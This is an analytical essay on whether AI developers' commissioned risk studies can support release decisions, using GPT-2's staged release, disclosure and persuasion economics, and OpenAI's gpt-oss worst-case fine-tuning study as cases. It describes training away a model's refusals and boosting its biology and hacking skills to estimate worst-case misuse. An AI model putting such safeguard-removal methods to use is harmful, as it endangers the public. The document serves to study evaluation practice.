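# Can risk studies commissioned by an AI developer be trusted as evidence for releasing a model?

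## Staged release and the studies done between stages

AI developers often have outsiders study the risks of a new model before releasing it or opening it to more people. A university group might measure how convincing the model's propaganda is. A panel of biologists might review the company's own tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The company then cites the findings when it explains its decision. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents such work as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

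A risk study is commissioned if the developer arranged it by paying the assessor (the outside person or organisation that does the work), giving the assessor access to the model, or both. The developer has money and reputation at stake, and it usually picks the assessor, sets the question and approves what the public reads. This leaves readers unsure how much to trust the result.

Many of these studies take place during a staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and gathers evidence between them. The steps can differ in model size, audience or form of access. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, including staged release. Solaiman also noted that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks at least, and sometimes years.

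The stakes of that research depend on what the developer releases. A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people send it queries, it can watch for abuse, add filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the file, making the model "open-weight", it can no longer do any of this. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, train it further and strip out its safeguards. Solaiman observed that downloadable models are hard to track and make it easier for users to disable controls such as content filters. If researchers find a problem after people have downloaded the model, the developer can hold back its next model but cannot recall this one.

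A company that hosts its model can treat a small launch as a test and reverse it, but a company that publishes weights needs its evidence before release, when outsiders can examine the finished model only with the company's permission. Commissioned studies are therefore especially important for open weights, and the developer has a lot of influence over them. The developer can still lose control of the schedule. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

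### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, checked the model for bias by reading at least 100 outputs per prompt, and built a detector for machine-written text, according to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Staff know the system better than outside researchers do and don't need permission to test it, but they work for the organisation that wants to release it.

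OpenAI divides its outside assessments into three forms. In an independent evaluation, the assessor runs tests on the model, ideally ones of its own design. In a methodology review, the assessor checks how the developer tested and interpreted the risk, without running the tests. Outside experts did this in 2025 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and give their impressions to the developer, which includes them in its own assessment.

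These differences affect what a clean result can mean. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, explains that a methodology review can expose a test that measures the wrong thing, such as a general microbiology quiz used as a test of weapons-making skill. Such a review cannot catch mistakes in how someone ran the test. Outside specialists also do not always act as a check on the developer. The Forum distinguishes assessments that scrutinise a developer's safety claims from work that mainly provides expertise the developer lacks. A reader who learns only that "external experts were involved" cannot tell which of these took place.

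Solaiman and colleagues also reviewed several studies from 2019 that nobody had commissioned. Adelani and colleagues adapted the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, built a comparable system called GROVER and studied how well it could detect its own output. They concluded that publishing large text generators would help defenders, but OpenAI's researchers agreed only in part. Independent researchers like these choose what to study and when to publish. But they can work only on models that have already been released or that they can afford to build, so their findings on a given model tend to come too late to inform the decision to release it.

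Five controls determine what a commissioned study is worth:

- **The question:** which risk the study covers, and what it compares the model with.
- **The access:** which version of the model the assessor sees, with what tools and for how long. Some assessors now have staff working inside the developer.
- **The choice and payment of the assessor**, including payment in kind.
- **Publication:** who approves the text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about their safety practices, that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models.
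- **The decision rule:** what result would make the developer delay, change or cancel the release.

### GPT-2 and its four partners

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, and in 2019 it did so with unusual fluency. OpenAI announced it that February in four sizes and released only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to fabricate news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months, and all four had open weights.

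| Release (2019) | Parameters | Mean credibility out of 10 (Cornell, October 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI reasoned that it could release the weaker ones first and use what it learned from them to decide about the stronger ones. But the largest model may do things the smaller ones cannot. OpenAI partly addressed this problem through partnerships that gave outside institutions access to larger models, including the 1.5 billion parameter version before its release.

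OpenAI had four partners in studying GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the model's use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on statistical detection of the model's output. When OpenAI released the last model in November, its report included studies from Cornell and Middlebury and described the Oregon and Texas projects as still under way.

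A non-commercial agreement governed the partnerships and, by OpenAI's account, took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues summarise its terms. A partner could use the model only for "Approved Uses" specified in its contract with OpenAI. It had to report on its research every four weeks and deliver a written account at the end. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. Either side could end the arrangement on 30 days' notice. The agreement capped OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

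The publication clause is narrower than a plain veto, because it rules out blocking a paper merely for being embarrassing. But the summary names no outside judge of what counts as a safety ground, and such grounds are easiest to argue when a paper finds that a model is dangerous. The summarised terms also don't require OpenAI to act on a partner's findings, or to give reasons if it doesn't.

### What Cornell measured

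Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the Cornell study, surveyed 200 people for each of the three larger models, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. OpenAI generated the test material, 300 stories per model, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain wrote a program to remove stray text such as advertisements, and nobody picked out the best stories by hand. Each respondent read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

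The 355 million parameter model scored significantly lower on credibility than the 774 million and 1.5 billion parameter models. The two larger models differed by 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. OpenAI wrote when it announced the final release that these results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the gain in credibility over the 774 million parameter version seemed low.

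The survey supports that inference only weakly. A difference that isn't statistically significant with 200 people per group may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected that more respondents would make it significant. They also noted that 19 respondents gave the largest model full marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the next-largest model. Those counts are small too, but the top ratings matter because a propagandist would use the best stories and discard the average ones. The survey was also narrow, since all the stories were generated from one sentence on one subject.

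The result depended more on the choice of comparison than on the statistics. OpenAI was estimating marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do, and in this survey it compared the new model with the one it had itself published in August. The increase between those two was small. The increase from the May model to the August model was larger, at 0.65 points, but both were already public by the time of the October report. The same research programme produced less reassuring results when it compared the models with human writing. In earlier Cornell surveys, with a person selecting the most readable outputs, respondents rated stories from the two largest models about as credible as genuine *Times* articles. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, the journal article that grew out of the work, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) concluded that people are largely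 unable to tell GPT-2's text from a human's.

That article also reports that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on policy, which is the best evidence in favor of OpenAI's decision. In a plain-language summary, Kreps and colleagues stressed that credible text isn't necessarily persuasive, at least on the topics they tested. This finding bears more directly on harm than a credibility score does, but it was published a year after OpenAI released the last weights.

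### What Middlebury found

CTEC's researchers tested whether someone could adapt GPT-2 to an extremist cause. They further trained copies of it on writing from four ideologies, generated about 50 prompted texts from each copy, and used software to compare the texts' vocabulary and topics with those of the source material. The output mostly matched the ideology each copy was trained on. In a small trial, an existing detector did much worse on the adapted models' output than on ordinary GPT-2 text, although it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

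So misuse was possible, but it was not known how well the generated text would work on readers, because CTEC had not yet run its planned survey of experts and lay people. The study also compared adapted models with the unadapted one, not different sizes of GPT-2, so it provided little evidence about how much the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters would add to the risk of misuse.

OpenAI still published the result, listing it second among the findings that accompanied the final release. This counts in favour of the arrangement, because a partner reported something unwelcome and the publication clause did not prevent publication. OpenAI contrasted the result with its own monitoring, which had found talk of misuse but no strong evidence of anyone doing it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that such monitoring would probably miss skilled and well-funded groups, such as those that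 work for states.

### Money, access and authorship

The published statements suggest that OpenAI gave its research partners access to the model, with no sign of cash payments. Kreps and colleagues disclosed that Kreps's personal research funds had paid for the Cornell work and that OpenAI had provided early access to GPT-2 in kind, under a non-disclosure agreement. The licence was royalty-free, so partners owed nothing for the model. There is less evidence about Middlebury, where CTEC announced the partnership without mentioning payment in either direction.

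Early access is valuable to researchers even without funding, and the hope of getting it again could make a partner less critical. The one follow-up from Middlebury still looks critical. Two of the CTEC researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), tested GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through OpenAI's academic access programme, which they credited with making the project possible. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, they reported that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text and warned of large-scale radicalisation if others built copies without safeguards. They did, however, call OpenAI's own preventive measures strong.

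The parties' ties were more visible in authorship than in funding. OpenAI's report lists fifteen authors, five of them from the Cornell and Middlebury teams, so assessors put their names to the document that defended the release. Miles Brundage, the third author on the Cornell journal article, worked for OpenAI. CTEC announced the GPT-2 study as a joint release with OpenAI. None of this suggests that anyone skewed a result, and co-authorship gave the partners a chance to correct OpenAI's account of their work. But it does mean that the partners' findings and OpenAI's conclusion are not independent judgements.

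### What would have stopped the release

In August 2019 OpenAI reported an earlier Cornell result in which 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *Times*. It wrote that this, together with similar findings about GROVER, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the same post it announced the release of the 774 million parameter model and said it planned to publish the largest one in a few months unless something like a partner's finding or a case of misuse intervened. It did not specify what sort of finding would change that plan. A later Cornell result made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model, and it did so in November.

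Detection followed a similar pattern. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful in practice. In November its own detector reached about 95 per cent, which OpenAI acknowledged was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had never made either figure a condition of release, so it broke no promise and was free to go ahead whatever the results.

OpenAI may well have been right to go ahead with the release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models, so holding back the weights was achieving less and less. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. These are respectable reasons, and they hardly depend on the partner studies.

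A reader undecided about whether the largest GPT-2 was safe to publish would have found a reassuring survey from a well-regarded university in the November announcement. How much the survey should have swayed that reader depends on how likely the same reassurance would have been if the model had been dangerous.

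## How much a favourable study proves when the developer controls it

Any risk study will sometimes clear a dangerous model and sometimes flag a safe one. An invented example shows how much these two error rates matter. Of 1,000 new models that look alike from outside, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe, so a model picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. A study reports "no concern" for 90 per cent of the safe models and 40 per cent of the dangerous ones.

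The study clears 630 safe models and 120 dangerous ones, so 16 per cent of the 750 cleared models are dangerous. A reader who sees "no concern" should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 30 per cent to 16. Of the other 250 models, 180 are dangerous, so an unfavourable result should raise the estimate to 72 per cent. This way of revising a belief is called Bayes' rule. The figures hold if the developer arranges one study and always publishes the result.

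A favourable result is reassuring only because the study clears safe models more often than dangerous ones. If it cleared 80 per cent of dangerous models instead of 40, a favourable result would lower the chance of danger only to 28 per cent. Readers usually have to guess this miss rate, and the developer can raise it without anyone writing a false sentence.

### Picking the result to show

Suppose the developer arranges three studies of the same quality and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. If the model is dangerous, the developer gets no favourable result only when all three studies raise a concern, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. So the developer can produce a favourable study for 235 of the 300 dangerous models and 699 of the 700 safe ones. A model with a published finding of "no concern" now has a 235 in 934 chance of being dangerous, or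 about 25 per cent. With ten studies, the chance is almost 30 per cent, nearly the same as the share of dangerous models overall, so the reader learns almost nothing from the publication.

The published study was done as carefully as before, but a reader who doesn't know about the other two will still arrive at 16 per cent, which is wrong. The error is smaller if the studies tend to make the same mistakes, because the developer then has less varied results to choose from. If all three would always agree, picking one changes nothing and 16 per cent is correct.

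Pressure on the assessor has a similar effect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that sometimes issues its honest report and sometimes issues whatever message the country's leader wants, and the audience cannot tell which. If readers of a single risk study saw an even chance that the developer had dictated its "no concern" finding, they should lower their estimate of the chance of danger only to 24 per cent.

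There are reasons to expect AI developers to disclose selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that they have an incentive to do so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that they may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to weak safeguards. Medicine has long had the same problem. Janssen (2018), in *The Whole Truth?*, cites an estimate that nearly half of the trials of treatments in current use are unpublished.

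### What silence means

Now suppose readers know that the developer arranged exactly one study and would publish a favourable result. If no result appears, the model must be one of the 250 that raised a concern, so readers should put the chance of danger at 72 per cent. They would have reached the same figure if the bad result had been published, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it.

Economists call the general version of this argument unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows the number, and any claim on the label must be true. A seller with a full box will say so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box isn't full, so a seller with 99 apples has a reason to label that box too, and the same reasoning applies to each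 lower number. Buyers therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that "at least six" means six. The result holds even for a monopolist with a poor product, who also ends up revealing its quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the best few, and the buyer can assume only that the rest are no better. The 25 per cent figure above applies to this second case, in which the reader expects one report however many studies the developer ran. If the developer could as easily have published all three studies but released only one favourable study, readers would infer that the other two had raised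 concerns, and the chance of danger would be 87 per cent.

All of this requires readers to know what evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledged that in the model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer cannot verify it, silence may only mean that there is nothing more to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In one, which later work has used widely, investors cannot tell whether the manager has any information to release.

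In the running example, let readers think it equally likely that the developer arranged a study and that it did not. Of the 300 dangerous models, 150 were never studied and another 90 got an unfavourable result that the developer hid. Of the 700 safe models, 350 were never studied and 35 had a hidden false alarm. That makes 625 silent cases, 240 of them dangerous, so readers should put the chance of danger at about 38 per cent. A developer with a bad result now has a clear choice between publishing it, at 72 per cent, and keeping quiet, at 38. The more certain readers are that a study exists, the less the developer gains by hiding it:

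| How likely readers think it is that a study was done | Chance of danger when nothing appears |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 72% |

Readers' suspicion also harms developers with nothing to hide. If a developer never arranged a study, its readers' estimate still rises from 30 per cent to 38, and the developer can't easily prove that it isn't withholding one. Later models follow the same logic. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms disclose more as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) found that managers release only sufficiently good news.

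If a developer announces that a study has begun, readers can learn something from its silence about the results, even if it never agreed to publish them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract under which the developer may block publication of the findings but must disclose the purpose and dates of the work. The announcement also needs to say when the study is due. Readers of OpenAI's final GPT-2 report could not tell whether the two unfinished partner studies were slow or had produced unwelcome results.

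### Would publishing everything help?

The obvious remedy is to require developers to register every study and publish every result. In theory, this has a drawback because it changes how much testing they choose to do.

Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, studied a biased sender who can hide both the results and the amount of research. The sender is tempted to do extra research to have more good results to pick from. Readers expect this and discount what they see, so the sender has to do the extra research to be believed, and ends up disclosing all of it. Being able to hide research leaves the sender worse off, but it can leave society better informed. A rule that forces disclosure removes the pressure to do extra research, so it can do harm. Henry also identified cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and the argument for such a rule is stronger in those cases.

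Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, considered a company and a regulator that agree about clear cases but disagree about borderline ones. This seems to fit many AI developers, which do not want to release a catastrophic model but will accept more risk than the public would. Herresthal found that a public record of tests can lead the company to stop testing while the results are in its favour, and that under some conditions both sides do better when the company tests in private.

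In the running example, the public accepts a release if the chance of danger is 20 per cent or less, the developer wants one at anything up to 60 per cent, and there is time for three studies. If every result is public, the developer stops after one favourable study, which puts the chance at 16 per cent. A second study that raised a concern would move it to 53 per cent, and the public would then reject a release the developer still wanted.

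If testing is private, one favourable study no longer satisfies the public, since the developer may have picked it from three. The developer has to show two favourable studies, so it runs all three. If only one comes out well, the chance that the model is dangerous is 87 per cent, and the developer drops the release. About 13 per cent of the models released this way are dangerous, compared with 16 per cent under the public record, and more of the safe models are released. But the public would do better still if it could make the developer run all three studies and publish them. The public record works less well because it lets the developer decide when to stop testing.

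Work on drug trials also finds that openness can discourage testing. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* concludes that a compulsory register of trials can lead to full disclosure even if publishing the results is voluntary. This is unravelling again, since readers can see from the register which results are missing. But such a register also makes trials less attractive to firms. After reporting became mandatory, new drugs were safer but there were fewer of them, with a potential loss to public health, according to NEOMA Business School's summary of work by Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh (2025). The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a drug company can't sell a drug without running trials, whereas an AI developer under no duty to commission studies could skip them and release the model anyway.

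### A test designed to pass

Publishing every result also leaves the developer free to choose a test that favours release. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the problem with a prosecutor who decides what to investigate and must, by law, report the full outcome to a judge. The judge is rational, knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can still raise the number of convictions well above the number of guilty defendants.

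Their numbers also apply to a developer seeking approval for a model, with the starting odds reversed from the running example. Only 30 per cent of models are safe, and the approver requires a 50 per cent chance of safety. With no test, the approver refuses every model. With a perfect test, the approver would accept 300 models in 1,000. The developer instead chooses a test that passes all 300 safe models and three sevenths of the 700 unsafe ones, which is another 300. A model that passes has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being safe, so the approver accepts 60 per cent of all models.

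The approver hasn't made a mistake, but only the developer has benefited from the study. If the approver had refused every model, it would have been right about the 700 unsafe ones. With the test, it is right about the 300 safe models it approves and the 400 unsafe ones it refuses, which is also 700.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that, in the most effective slanted test, a pass is generally just strong enough evidence to change the decision and a fail leaves no doubt. In the example, every model that fails is unsafe. Readers should therefore give a failure on a developer's own test great weight and a pass much less.

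The same method works with the original odds, where 70 per cent of models are safe and the public accepts a 20 per cent chance of danger. The study that clears 90 per cent of safe models and 40 per cent of dangerous ones gets 750 models in 1,000 approved. An easier test, which clears every safe model and seven twelfths of the dangerous ones, gets 875 approved, and the chance that an approved model is dangerous is then exactly 20 per cent.

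A real developer can't set error rates this precisely, but it can choose easier tasks or a shorter trial, and it will have some idea which way each choice shifts the result. In *Persuasion bias in science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2017) modelled three ways for a researcher to slant an experiment. The researcher can choose which subjects to include, choose which of them get the treatment, or report selectively, and only selective reporting involves hiding a result.

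Real readers may also be less careful than these models assume. In a laboratory test of that work, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the people playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those judging the results behaved significantly differently from its predictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow noted that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, and suggested this may be because the intended audience isn't fully rational or because the funders can distort results afterwards.

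### What can make a developer believable

The models so far describe a developer that seeks approval only once. Grossman deliberately assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make conditions as favourable to concealment as possible. But most AI developers plan to release another model. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) recounts Klein and Leffler's (1981) argument that sellers keep quality high when future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating now. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects to need public trust for later releases has a reason to commission honest studies now.

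A developer's concern for its reputation keeps its studies honest only if people eventually find out when a study was wrong. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice will embarrass its maker within days. A model that could help someone build a weapon may be public for years before anyone tries, and a study that wrongly cleared it would look correct until then. The developer also has to care enough about the future, and one that believes it must release now or lose its market has less reason to protect its reputation.

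Liability can also make a favourable study more credible. Grossman showed that when buyers can't check a claim about quality, a seller can offer a warranty against a failure they will be able to see. A car maker can't prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will distrust a maker that offers less than full cover. A developer that accepted liability for the harm its model caused would back its safety study in the same way. This would be most convincing for moderate harms that a court could trace to the model, and weaker for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth or for misuse of downloaded weights by someone nobody could identify.

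A developer that is very eager to release a model can still commission an informative study, provided that bad news would change what it wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow also considered a lobby group that commissions a study to influence a politician, where the policy is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. If the group's preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, its best choice is a study that reveals them fully, however extreme the position it otherwise leans towards. If the dependence is too weak, it commissions no study.

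Readers can't observe motives, though, so they trust honest developers' studies less than they would if they could. Suppose half of developers run one study and always publish it, while the other half run three and show a favourable one. A reader who sees a single "no concern" and can't tell which kind of developer produced it should put the chance of danger at 21 per cent, rather than the 16 per cent that would be right if the developer were known to be honest. An honest developer can distinguish itself by publishing results that a selective one would have withheld. OpenAI did this when it published Middlebury's finding about extremist text, which made the rest of the GPT-2 report somewhat more credible.

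Competition is a less dependable check on what developers disclose than it might seem. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that drug firms in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose their trial results, and that they seemed to prioritise secrecy. Grossman, by contrast, thought it obvious that good sellers in an open market would reveal their quality to distinguish themselves from bad ones. AI developers also have trade secrets, and a detailed risk study can reveal some of them.

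Outsiders who can run their own tests are a stronger check. The slanted test above leaves an approver balanced at exactly 50 per cent, so even slight evidence against the model would reverse the decision. A developer that expects outsiders to retest the model has reason to choose a stricter test, so that the model's approval survives. Open weights make retesting easy, though only after release, so the developer has a strong incentive not to publish a study that others will quickly discredit.

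## Who decides what the study asks

In 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it planned to publish, on questions about how to create a biological threat. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts. Both results are correct, but a developer that wanted the model to look harmless could have published only the first.

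A developer makes choices like this before an assessor starts work. It decides which risks to study, what kind of attacker to assume, how hard to test the model, what to compare it with and which questions to leave out. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model deals with a test that passes too many dangerous AI models, but a test can also make no errors and still measure the wrong thing.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

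OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes and concentrated its safety work on the larger model. Its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could push gpt-oss to High by training it further after release.

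*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained a model as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

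The training raised the biology scores substantially but barely changed the cybersecurity scores. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and no model in the study could carry out an attack on a simulated network unaided. Overall, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and OpenAI published the weights.

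This was a harder test than other developers had set themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that the makers of recent open models had estimated possible harms by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are of little use for open weights because anyone can train the refusals away.

### The risks and the attacker

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was far from the High capability level in this area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. OpenAI did test the unaltered model on software and research tasks, where it did no better than the company's earlier models.

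The fine-tuning study also left out the risks that had worried OpenAI in 2019. For example, nobody repeated Middlebury's extremism experiment with gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does report how well the released model resists requests for extremist content, but fine-tuning removes that resistance. OpenAI had a defensible reason to concentrate on biology and cybersecurity, where the worst outcomes are more severe, but the "worst case" in the study's title covers only these two kinds of harm.

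Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Most people who might misuse the model have far less.

Even so, the definition excludes some plausible routes to harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's methods and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm, but a novice could download the retrained model. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases. They matter especially for open weights, because people routinely publish altered versions of other developers' models, including many with the refusals removed.

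The meaning of a score also depends on assumptions about the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. That is too many for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but a well-funded group may be able to afford it when searching publicly available code for flaws on its own machines.

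OpenAI put considerable but limited effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. The researchers used the company's own training system and tried several further techniques for cybersecurity, none of which added more than four percentage points. But their specialist datasets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. These shortfalls make the model look safer than it is, so the scores are a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

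### Compared with what

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss for absolute risk, meaning how much harm the fine-tuned model could enable regardless of what else was available, and for marginal risk, meaning how much harm it could add beyond models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, arguing that a developer can do little about an open model once it is released. If thousands of people have already downloaded an equally capable model, withholding another one doesn't protect anyone.

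The choice of models for comparison considerably changes a study's result. The biology study compared OpenAI's model with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biotechnology risks, which tested the model on its own sets of biology questions.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Compared with | Result in biology |
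|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | o3 with refusals removed | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others |
| Fine-tuned | DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better on average |
| Fine-tuned | The three rivals, not fine-tuned | The most capable in general |
| As released, without browsing | The three rivals, not fine-tuned | A rival at or near its score on most tests |

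A developer could write an accurate press release from any row of this table. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to open models' biological capabilities but did not significantly advance them.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, saying it lacked the capacity. It therefore compared the worst case for gpt-oss with something milder than the worst case for its rivals. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 on a test and an untouched rival scores 46. If the same training would have raised the rival to 49, the real gap is one point, but the measured gap is four. Because this bias overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, it makes OpenAI's claim that the added risk is small more believable.

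Other parts of the claim are weaker. On TroubleshootingBench, a new test that OpenAI built from laboratory protocols unavailable online, gpt-oss beat all its rivals by a statistically significant margin even before malicious fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study has no direct evidence of how its hacking skills compare with those of other open models. Their reassurance about cybersecurity depends on gpt-oss performing poorly in absolute terms.

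Test scores also omit practical differences. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be easier to run or fine-tune than another with the same score. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs less hardware makes the same capability available to more people, which also increases risk.

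Whether the models reached "expert level" on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge also depends on which human score the developer chooses as the standard. Every model scored above 63 per cent, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of individual experts, but none scored above the 80 per cent that the experts achieved when their most common answer to each question counted as their joint answer.

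#### A yardstick that moves

OpenAI's study at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. According to the model card, the level these two models had reached confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model itself any safer.

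OpenAI was right to update the comparison, since the new models were already public. But SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so the outside tests covered only the older rival, which gpt-oss outperformed. OpenAI's own staff made the later, more favourable comparison.

If every developer reasons this way, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. Suppose open models become unacceptably dangerous at a score of 80, and the best one available scores 60. A developer releases a model that scores 64 and correctly describes the increase as small. A competitor then releases one that scores 68 and justifies it by comparison with the model at 64. After three more 4-point increases, the best open model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

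### What METR could recommend

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. The reviewers could still influence the experiments on gpt-oss because OpenAI had not finished them.

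OpenAI also required each recommendation to concern better elicitation or additional evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of these rules also allowed suggestions for mitigations. METR made no overall assessment of the model's capabilities and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, so its review of the study was not an approval of the release.

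METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It understood that OpenAI had reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR's own table shows eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations and one of three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the single suggested mitigation. The ninth that OpenAI reported may be a highly urgent request for clear criteria for a High rating, which METR counted as only partly met because OpenAI kept its thresholds private. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out the other five urgent recommendations.

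OpenAI's model card combines the three reviewers' advice, so it can't be used to settle the difference. It reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had called urgent. However, METR's table suggests that OpenAI was more willing to improve the tests it had chosen than to add new ones. Each proposal was supposed to be feasible within 14 business days, though OpenAI may not have had time to do them all.

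The card gives reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations:

- **More attempts per task.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
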